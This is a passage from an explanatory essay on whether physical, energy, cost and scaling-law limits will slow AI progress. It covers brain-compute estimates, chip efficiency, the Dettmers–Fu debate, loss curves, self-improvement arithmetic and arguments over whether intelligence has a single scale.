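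Other methods give higher numbers. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and a very detailed model of single neurons could imply 10²¹. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He compares his method to studying an old steel bridge to estimate how many bricks a new one would need. This may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many.

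Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one H100 does as much arithmetic per second as a human brain but uses 35 times the power.

The H100 falls much further behind the brain on memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. AI models use far less. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about one for every 60 synapses, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. Nobody knows how much of the brain's storage a machine needs to copy, and Carlsmith stresses that people could have enough hardware and still not know how to write or train the software.

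### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A box containing one gas molecule shows where the formula comes from. The molecule represents 0 if it is in the left half of the box and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. A piston can do this by pushing in from the right until only the left half remains. Squeezing a one-molecule gas into half its volume takes kT ln 2 of work, and that energy leaves the box as heat.

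Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) express Landauer's limit as 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, and describe this as far above anything current hardware achieves. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The comparison is a little unfair, because one multiplication erases many bits. Carlsmith calculates that a 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit could still perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s if its circuits erased as many bits per operation as present ones do. That is more than 300,000 times as many operations per joule as an H100 manages.

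A computer that keeps enough information to run every step backwards erases nothing, so in theory it can avoid Landauer's limit and compute with almost no loss of heat. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that such a machine needs a supply of blank memory, which is itself a resource. Once the memory is full, erasing it takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

### The room left in present chips

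Engineers will reach practical limits long before Landauer's. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient processors can become with CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all computers.

They start from the energy a transistor needs to store a bit reliably. Random heat would keep flipping a bit that had only the bare minimum behind it, so a dependable one needs 10 to 100 times more. Even a 4-bit multiplication, the cheapest they consider, switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps as many as 3,000 once the control circuits are included. Each switch also has to charge a length of wire, which takes

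E = C · L · V²

where C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge it holds for each volt), L is its length and V is the voltage. With their figures for an H100, which are 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre and 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, and today's 0.7 volts, this comes to about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is some 8,000 times Landauer's minimum for a single wire.

Smaller transistors shorten the wires, and lowering the voltage helps a great deal because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Capacitance has hardly changed since 2007. Combining the plausible ranges, Ho and his co-authors estimated a limit about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of about five. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years, so the technology would reach its limit in the 2040s.

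The estimate leaves out reversible circuits, optical links and memory that performs calculations, so the true ceiling may be higher. But it is optimistic in treating the wires that Ho and his co-authors measured inside the arithmetic unit as typical, because fetching data from main memory involves much longer ones. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks that moving data over these longer distances is what will stop progress.

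### The argument from memory

Dettmers complains that people discuss superintelligence as if it were a pure idea, when "computation is physical". His argument runs as follows:

1. A computer has to bring pieces of data together before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make the calculating much cheaper but do far less for the moving.
2. Memory has therefore taken over almost the whole area of each chip. Adding more calculating units is easy, but they would stand idle waiting for data.
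3. The performance that a dollar buys peaked around 2018. Since then chips have improved through one-off changes, such as faster memory and numbers with 16 bits, then 8, then 4.
4. These changes have run their course. What remains is to arrange whole racks and data centres better, and those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. Each further step in AI ability takes exponentially more computing, and better chips no longer absorb the cost.

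He concluded in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He added that a superintelligence could not overcome this limit, because chips and the standard design of language models are already close to the physical optimum.

The figures that Ho and his co-authors collected support Dettmers's first step. An operation on 16-bit numbers uses about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each). Reading one bit from main memory uses about 5,000, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80,000, more than 500 times as much as calculating with it. Dettmers says that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire does grow that way, but by the formula above the energy grows only in proportion to the length.

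He is also right that the gains from lower precision are limited. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers means moving an eighth as much data. It also cuts the energy for arithmetic about 64-fold, because the work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. From 4 bits, the number of bits can be halved only twice more, and accuracy suffers along the way. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek already distributes V4 in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

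The claim about 2018 is partly true. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of that time, at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. But memory bandwidth rose from 0.9 to 3.35 terabytes per second, only about a quarter more per dollar.

### Idle hardware

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, answered Dettmers within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs typically use about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity, and chips that answer users' questions often use less than 10%. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. He calls existing models a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet used clusters of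 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

Utilisation is only 20% mostly for the reason Dettmers gives, which is that chips are held up by reading data from memory. This makes the fivefold gain that full utilisation would bring without new chips harder to get than it looks. To write one token, a language model has to read all the parameters it is using. In 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes up two bytes and needs about two operations, or one operation per byte. An H100 reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it can perform only 3.35 × 10¹² operations a second for a single user, a third of 1% of what its arithmetic units could do.

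Serving many users together raises the figure, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 20 users it reaches about 7%, consistent with Fu's single-digit result. The percentage cannot rise indefinitely, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, and people dislike waiting for a batch to fill.

Dettmers and Fu largely agree about the facts but disagree about how much software can reduce the time processors spend waiting for data. In the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which brought them together in January, Dettmers stressed the separation of memory from processor, while Fu stressed the performance that better software could recover.

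SemiAnalysis's description of V4's release is evidence for Fu's argument. On the first day, software problems kept one of AMD's newest chips from using the 4-bit version, even though the chip was not at its physical limit, and testers had to run V4 entirely in 8-bit numbers.

Fu also says that AI agents can already help write kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that do the calculating on these chips. He regards kernels as some of the hardest software to write. If he is right, AI could help make better use of its own hardware. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, is more cautious. It considers it plausible that agents can find good solutions to textbook problems in AI training but can't improve the heavily optimised methods that leading companies use.

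Even if Fu is right, the remaining gains are finite, because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. Going from 20% to full use would be another one-off gain. It would postpone the limit that worries Dettmers by making training five times as efficient and running trained models perhaps twenty times as efficient.

### What happened in 2026

One of the two years that Dettmers allowed has passed, and chips have kept improving. Nvidia presented its Rubin chip in January 2026 and said that it would train models with 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations a second as its predecessor, Blackwell, and read its memory 2.8 times as fast. Some of the increase comes from drawing more power, so the gain per joule is smaller. Dettmers had named better memory as one of the few improvements still to come, so Rubin is less of a surprise for him than it first appears. But memory speed is what holds chips back,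 and a 2.8-fold gain in it is more than a minor refinement.

The training results are harder to reconcile with his forecast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the prediction errors, measured as log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that this stage of training has not levelled off. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

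In *gw's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with computing power available that its earlier models had not used. On that account, the company was catching up, and the steep part of the line should flatten once the backlog is gone.

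That would fit Dettmers's expectation that one-off gains will run out. But it fits Fu's view at least as well, because he meant a stock of unused computing power when he called models a lagging indicator. OpenAI's curve shows each model's error but not how much computing went into it, so we can't use it to decide between the explanations.

Progress did not depend on pretraining alone either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated by April on three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train further by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Dettmers had written that scaling in 2026 and 2027 had "better work out better" than in 2025, and in 2026 it did. His forecast could still come true in 2027, but nothing in the published results so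 far suggests that progress is nearing a limit.

### Whether brains have reached an energy limit

Dettmers supports his case with biology, claiming that a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy and that humans could grow larger brains than other primates only because cooking made more calories available. He argues that a pregnant woman, who has to feed two brains, could not absorb enough food if brains were any bigger. He concludes that human intelligence is already at a physical limit and that digital computing is close to the same one.

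There is some evidence that energy limits human intelligence. Neurons use a lot of energy, and in 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated that people living on raw food would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support their brains and bodies. There is also a serious hypothesis that pregnancy pushes a mother's metabolism towards its maximum. However, a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so a limit on what a mother can supply before birth does not directly limit how much the brain grows afterwards. Brain size also varies a good deal between healthy adults and is only weakly related to their intelligence, which suggests that energy is not the only limit on intelligence.

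The larger problem is the step from limits on brains to limits on machines. A 20-watt brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day, the energy in four bananas. Doubling that would have been a heavy burden for ancestors who had to find every calorie, but the extra energy is negligible for a data centre. A 1-gigawatt site uses as much power as 50 million brains, and its size isn't limited by pregnancy and birth.

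*Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a discussion of an earlier essay by Dettmers, draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. It argues that much of the brain's peculiar design may be a response to the limits evolution faced, namely 20 watts of power and a skull that could pass through the birth canal. A designer without those limits would probably build something quite different. Carlsmith similarly lists evolution's handicaps, including slow, unreliable components and the inability to start again from scratch, as a reason to think that a machine might match the brain with less computing than his estimates suggest.

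Brains and chips both use energy to compute. Evolution stopped enlarging the brain when the benefit of extra thinking no longer justified the extra food it required. The same trade-off applies to a data centre, but the operator buys the extra energy at the price of electricity.

### What it costs to run a thinking machine

At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for American industry, a 20-watt brain would use about 5 cents of electricity a day, and a chip that draws 1 kilowatt uses $2.40. If the two do the same work, the chip is 50 times less efficient, but its electricity still costs much less than the $200 that someone paid $25 an hour earns in an eight-hour day.

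The chip itself costs more than its electricity. Ho and his co-authors calculated that running an H100 for five years, roughly its useful life, uses about $3,000 worth of power, a tenth of the purchase price. Spread over those five years, the chip costs 68 cents an hour and its electricity 7 cents. The cost of a machine with a brain's computing power then depends on which estimate of the brain is right:

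| Computing power needed | H100 chips | Power | Electricity per hour | Chips and electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 0.7 kW | $0.07 | $0.75 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 70 kW | $7 | $75 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 7 MW | $700 | $7,500 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1 million | 700 MW | $70,000 | $750,000 |

These figures are for chips running at full speed. At 20% utilisation, the costs would be five times as high, or $3.75 an hour in the first row, which is still well below the wage. In the second row, the machine is too expensive for most work.

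*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the third row, a machine that needs 10,000 high-end chips to control one robot, and accepts that some scenarios in which AI displaces people would not work if AI needed that much hardware. It also notes that some people expect human-level AI never to matter because of requirements like these.

The table describes 2023 chips, though. If chips became 200 times as efficient, as Ho and his co-authors think possible, the electricity for the third row would cost about $3.50 an hour. Only the last row, which Carlsmith considers unlikely, would still cost more than $300 an hour in electricity at the limit of present technology.

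Real agents give a more direct test than brain estimates because they show what useful work costs on existing machines. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the cost of running the best agents is rising exponentially, and that some now cost nearly as much per hour as people. Energy is a small part of that cost. If electricity makes up one part in eleven of the cost of the hardware and its power, an agent that costs $50 an hour uses at most $4.50 worth, or 45 kilowatt-hours. It would use more than 2,000 times as much power as a brain, but its owner would still pay mainly for chips, software and the developer's profit. Electricity would make up a larger share of the cost if chip makers cut their margins, because Ho and his co-authors point out that power already costs about as much as manufacturing the chips.

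### When power supply becomes the limit

Energy is a small part of the cost of one machine, but it can limit how many machines there are. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 a year by 2030. The first sites to draw about 1 gigawatt for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, were due for completion in 2026.

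The price of electricity will not stop companies from adding more AI chips. If it tripled, the five-year cost of an H100 chip and its power would rise from $33,000 to $39,000, or 18%. Construction time is a bigger obstacle, because power stations, transformers and grid connections can take years to build, while chips arrive in months. A company can avoid part of the delay by generating power on its own site.

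If one company's largest site used 1 gigawatt in 2026 and doubled its power every year, it would need 512 gigawatts in 2035, about as much electricity as the whole United States now uses on average. Growth at that rate cannot last ten years. Once power stopped growing, the available computing would grow only as fast as chips became more efficient, which has historically been about 30% a year, compared with 160% a year when power was also doubling. Better software could add to that growth. A power shortage would therefore slow progress that depends on more computing, but it would not set a fixed limit on what machines can do.

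The supply of electricity would also limit how many people machines could replace. About 3.6 billion people work. A machine running around the clock could replace about four people on a 40-hour week, so replacing everyone would take some 860 million machines. If each needed one H100, which draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, they would use 1,200 gigawatts, a third of all the electricity the world generates. At 20% utilisation, they would need more than the world generates. So even on Carlsmith's best guess, a machine as good as a person could be cheap to run long before there was enough power to run one for everybody.

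Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that waste heat will be the main limit on AI in the coming decades, because nearly every joule a computer uses ends up warming the planet. The principle is sound, but computing would have to grow enormously before its own heat mattered as much as the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Those gases trap heat at a rate of roughly 1,500 terawatts, more than 400 times the world's electricity generation. Solar power also adds little heat because, as Zhu and Zhu note, it only redirects sunlight that the Earth receives anyway.

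The arguments from energy and hardware support a claim about the resources capable machines need. They are strongest as limits on how many such machines the world can run and how quickly that number can grow. They limit how capable one machine can be only if the highest estimates of the brain's computing power are right and chips stop improving soon.

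## Rising costs of each further improvement

Even if chips and electricity stay plentiful, each improvement in AI may cost more than the one before, so that steady progress takes resources that keep multiplying. No budget can multiply forever, so progress would eventually slow, possibly before machines outperform people at nearly everything.

### The arithmetic of scaling laws

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and several colleagues put numbers on this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss, the prediction error that pretraining reduces, followed the formula

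L = k · C^(−a)

where C is the amount of computing that goes into training, k is a constant and a is about 0.05. Multiplying the computing by m therefore multiplies the loss by m^(−0.05):

| Computing multiplied by | Loss falls to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. If a training run costs $100 million, one with half the loss would cost about $100 trillion at the same prices, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

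The formula has no floor, although the unpredictable part of any text sets one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor in 2022:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 after rounding. No amount of computing could halve that total, because 1.69 of it is the floor. Halving the avoidable part takes about 100 times more computing. That is still a steep price, and the next halving costs another hundredfold, but it is a long way from a million.

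### What a small fall in loss is worth

Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next token in a test text, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct next token rose only from 37% to 47%. Kaplan's 2020 formula implies that this change takes about 200 times more computing, although he fitted it to different text, so the estimate is rough. Over the same range, OpenAI's models went from often failing at school mathematics to settling research problems.

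A small fall in average loss can reflect a large gain of this kind, because most tokens are easy and whether the whole text works depends on a few. Suppose one token in a hundred is the crucial step of an argument, and a better model gives the right step a probability of 50% instead of 1%. The average loss falls by only (ln 50)/100, or about 0.04. Small gains per token also multiply over a long text. If the average loss falls by 0.23, a typical 100-token passage becomes about ten billion (e²³) times more probable.

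Nobody knows how to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the scale each ability would appear. A sceptic therefore can't infer that small falls in loss will bring only small gains in ability. For the same reason, Pachocki's expectation of further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation.

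The loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress the loss misses. He compared 19 downloadable reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. He isn't sure that the leading companies' private models follow the same pattern. If they do, about half of recent progress would have happened even if pretraining had stood still.

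### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

The $100 trillion figure is based on constant prices and methods. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates of change. Computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Effective computing therefore grows tenfold each year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes six years.

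Spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware in one year, annual spending at that growth rate would match the world economy about six years later. If spending stayed constant, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the millionfold increase would take about nine years instead of six.

Improving algorithms has also required a fast-growing number of researchers. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains to many small changes that add up. If such changes get harder to find, the threefold rate will fall unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

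### When ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that further improvements took increasing research effort in one field after another. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at a constant rate.

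In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines until people are far behind. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet the resources that go into science have grown exponentially while progress, in his judgement, has been roughly linear. He expected any self-improving system to have similar diminishing returns, since improving one part of it makes some other part the bottleneck.

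Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI treats self-improvement as part of the wider question of how ability grows with resources. He pointed to the game of Go, where programs had recently improved very fast without designing their own successors. He also compared 2017 with 1517, when someone shown the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. Whether five centuries of such change count as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chollet's evidence also comes from human brains, which stayed much the same throughout. It shows the effect of adding more people of similar ability, which may be a poor guide to the effect of improving the researchers themselves.

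The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case for this view in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the claim that self-improving machines would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed people. Chalmers's argument for that claim relies on a proportionality premise, that a designer who is 10% more intelligent can design a system 10% more intelligent than before. If ideas get harder to find, the premise fails, and each generation adds less than the last. Thorstad adds that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, that any slow step will hold up the rest, and that hardware has physical limits. He also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power, citing chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, where exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

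That last point is weaker than it looks, at least for chess. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of winning of about ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one, so the odds of winning rise exponentially as the rating rises steadily. Thorstad's argument also leaves room for machines that surpass people at a steady pace, without an intelligence explosion.

### Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades

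In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the two-year doubling time of computer speed once the researchers were themselves running on the computers. If each doubling takes the same amount of thinking, the first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Bloom and his co-authors found that this assumption is false, because each doubling takes more thinking than the last. But doublings would still come faster and faster as long as each took less than twice as much thinking as the one before.

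Suppose each doubling takes g times as much research as the one before, and also doubles the number of artificial researchers. The next doubling then takes g/2 times as long. If g is less than 2, each doubling comes faster than the last. If g is more than 2, each comes more slowly and the process fades. For Moore's law, an 18-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings gives

g = 18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15

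So if machines could do all of the research, and doubling the number of researchers doubled their output, an intelligence explosion would be possible even with the figure that sceptics cite to show that each improvement takes more research than the last. Chip research meets neither condition, because it needs factories and slow experiments. Research on algorithms comes closer to meeting the first, because it needs only computers, but there is no comparably long record from which to estimate g.

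If effective computing grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues describe, the number of artificial researchers could grow twentyfold in about 16 months. The chip industry took some 40 years to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. After a decade of such growth, every AI system that can run today could have ten billion copies, more than there are people. Even if ideas became harder to find at the historical rate, a workforce growing this fast could easily make up for the added difficulty.

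The copies would compete for chips, however, both to run on and to use in their experiments. If testing an idea takes a large cluster for a week, a twentyfold increase in researchers creates a queue unless the number of clusters rises too. More work also does not mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have made each researcher more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but it may be much less than eightfold.

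The tenfold rate is partly a product of human research and money, so a forecast that uses it to show that research will not slow down assumes part of its conclusion.

### A list of frictions

Genewein and colleagues offer the most systematic current account of what could slow AI down. They consider four routes beyond human-level AI: bigger versions of existing systems, a new kind of system, large groups of systems working together, and systems that improve their successors. The possible frictions include:

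- New abilities may need exponentially more computing, so that even tenfold growth a year brings slow progress.
- High-quality data may run out, although systems could generate their own through practice.
- Investment in hardware may stop growing at its present rate.
- Present methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.
- More advanced systems may each need much more computing, which would leave room for fewer copies.
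- Some tasks may still need people, who would then hold up the rest.
- Physical experiments take time, and the abstraction barrier may be real.

A shortage of text would hurt bigger versions of existing systems most and matter much less to a large group of copies, while rising computing costs would affect all four routes. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each friction as an open question, but think the trend might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective computing by 1,000. By Kaplan's 2020 formula, that would cut the loss by 29%, somewhat more than the 23% reduction from GPT-3.5 to the model that produced the mathematical results.

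### The pretraining record up to 2026

OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models look like a plateau for most of the period. Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Outside the company, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had already discussed reports of disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs. It noted that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the largest runs then known, did not seem qualitatively much better than models trained with far less computing.

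Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration beginning in early 2026, although Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Part of the change could come from the measurement. The sample of test text is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Recent models also train on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code in particular. Ivanov's data are evidence against this last explanation, because his result changed little whether he measured the loss of his 19 models on web pages, code or a mixture of other text.

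By Kaplan's formula, starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year corresponds to about 1.6 times more effective computing, far below the tenfold yearly trend, and a fall of 0.156 corresponds to about 45 times more, far above it. This pattern fits gw's explanation, that OpenAI cleared a backlog all at once, better than a lasting change in how much extra computing lowers the loss. Anthropic's curve also fits gw's explanation better. Techkoll reports that METR judged Anthropic's loss to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

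METR found no matching break in capability scores in 2026, either in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. Three of its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise while loss stays the same. Kaplan makes a related point about reinforcement learning, which according to Techkoll brought Anthropic large gains in capability but almost no improvement in loss.

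The index had sped up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that the increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025. On this reading, each company's progress sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and was steady before and after. The best score in Epoch AI's table rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 13 points a year.

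### What a plateau would look like

The loss must level off eventually, however AI develops. If it kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in less than five years, which would require a model to predict every token of a programmer's code with certainty. A flatter curve in 2028 or 2029 could therefore simply mean that the test text had little predictable structure left to learn.

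A curve plotted against dates can also go flat because a company stopped adding computing or failed to use it well, as OpenAI's apparently did from 2023 to 2025. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation instead. On that chart, a true plateau would show models predicting no better with ten or a hundred times more effective computing, while their prediction error was still well above any plausible floor. No company has published the figures needed for this check.

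Evidence of a plateau in ability would also have to include capability scores flattening on tests that models had not yet mastered, while companies kept expanding reinforcement learning. That did not happen between 2023 and 2025, and it has not happened since. The measure closest to showing a plateau is WeirdML, the only one of four on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and its scores have still risen in a straight line.

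None of this rules out a slowdown in a year or two. Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential until quite late, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when the frictions on AI research will start to slow it.

Rising costs are a good reason to expect progress to slow once spending stops multiplying, and to doubt that self-improvement would run away within weeks. They give no reason to expect the slowdown at the human level, because the formulas do not include human performance.

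## Uneven ability across tasks

Scaling formulas and capability indexes place every model on a single scale, which leads people to ask when models will reach the human level. Some critics reply that no such scale exists, because a machine may be far better than people at one task and worse than a child at the next, and they see no sensible way to combine the two. Other critics accept that machines could surpass people at nearly everything, but expect large weak spots to last for a long time because of the way developers train AI.

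### Whether intelligence has one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against ranking intelligence on a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He compared the idea to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Nobody can rank a parrot, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

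Kelly also denied that any mind is general-purpose. Human minds evolved to survive on this planet, and engineers know that a design can't be the best at everything. Kelly expected machines to beat people in many dimensions, but thought that "no one entity will do all we do better". He pointed out that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone, yet no single machine does everything physical that an average person does.

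Kelly's first conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. If abilities are separate numbers, a system that scores 8, 7 and 9 still beats one that scores 5, 6 and 4. Having many dimensions means only that some pairs of systems can't be ranked. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a sharper reply in *Human Compatible* (2019). Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning it is meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees' survival still depends on people.

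The point about trade-offs is true of systems of a fixed size. A general model with a thousand times the computing power can beat a small specialist, and general language models have displaced many programs built for a single language task, such as summarising. A general system can also use a specialist when it needs one, just as a person can open a chess program.

*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange with Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard. Pinker defends the use of IQ tests to compare people. Those who do well on one part tend to do well on the others, and statisticians can extract a common factor from the scores. But he likens this factor to the overall rating in a car magazine. Cars with powerful engines tend to have good sound systems too, and nobody learns how to build an engine from that correlation. He adds that simple programs have beaten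 everyone at several parts of an IQ test since the 1970s.

He then compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". Anyone can define a superpower as flight, enormous strength and X-ray vision, and would recognise Superman if they met him. But no single physiology produces all these abilities, so no drug that makes athletes stronger will ever scale up to them. Machines can fly and see X-rays, but they use a different technology for each.

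Aaronson answered that a thing people could recognise is at least coherent, so the only remaining question is whether physics allows it. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device that does calculations, plays music, stores books and orders food. The sceptic would reasonably ask what such different abilities could have in common, and the answer is that one kind of machine can run a program for each.

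Whether Pinker's comparison holds therefore depends on whether different mental abilities have a shared cause in machines. He had fair grounds to doubt this in 2022, when he could attribute AI's successes to engineering aimed at particular problems. Since then, much the same training has produced models that translate, write programs and prove theorems. Models' scores on different tests are also correlated. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model 166 overall on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The best models have been gaining about 13 points a year, so the six-point gap between the two subjects equals less than half a year of progress. But most tests in such indexes have answers that a computer can grade, and abilities may rise together mainly on tasks of that kind.

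In a podcast interview in December 2025, Yann LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people handle the physical world and one another well but play chess badly compared with computers, and they think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine most of the problems they can't solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that every finite system has to specialise somewhat, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

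LeCun replied with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries a 0 or a 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two categories. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, at 32 bits each, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible wirings, so it can perform only a tiny fraction of the possible sorting tasks.

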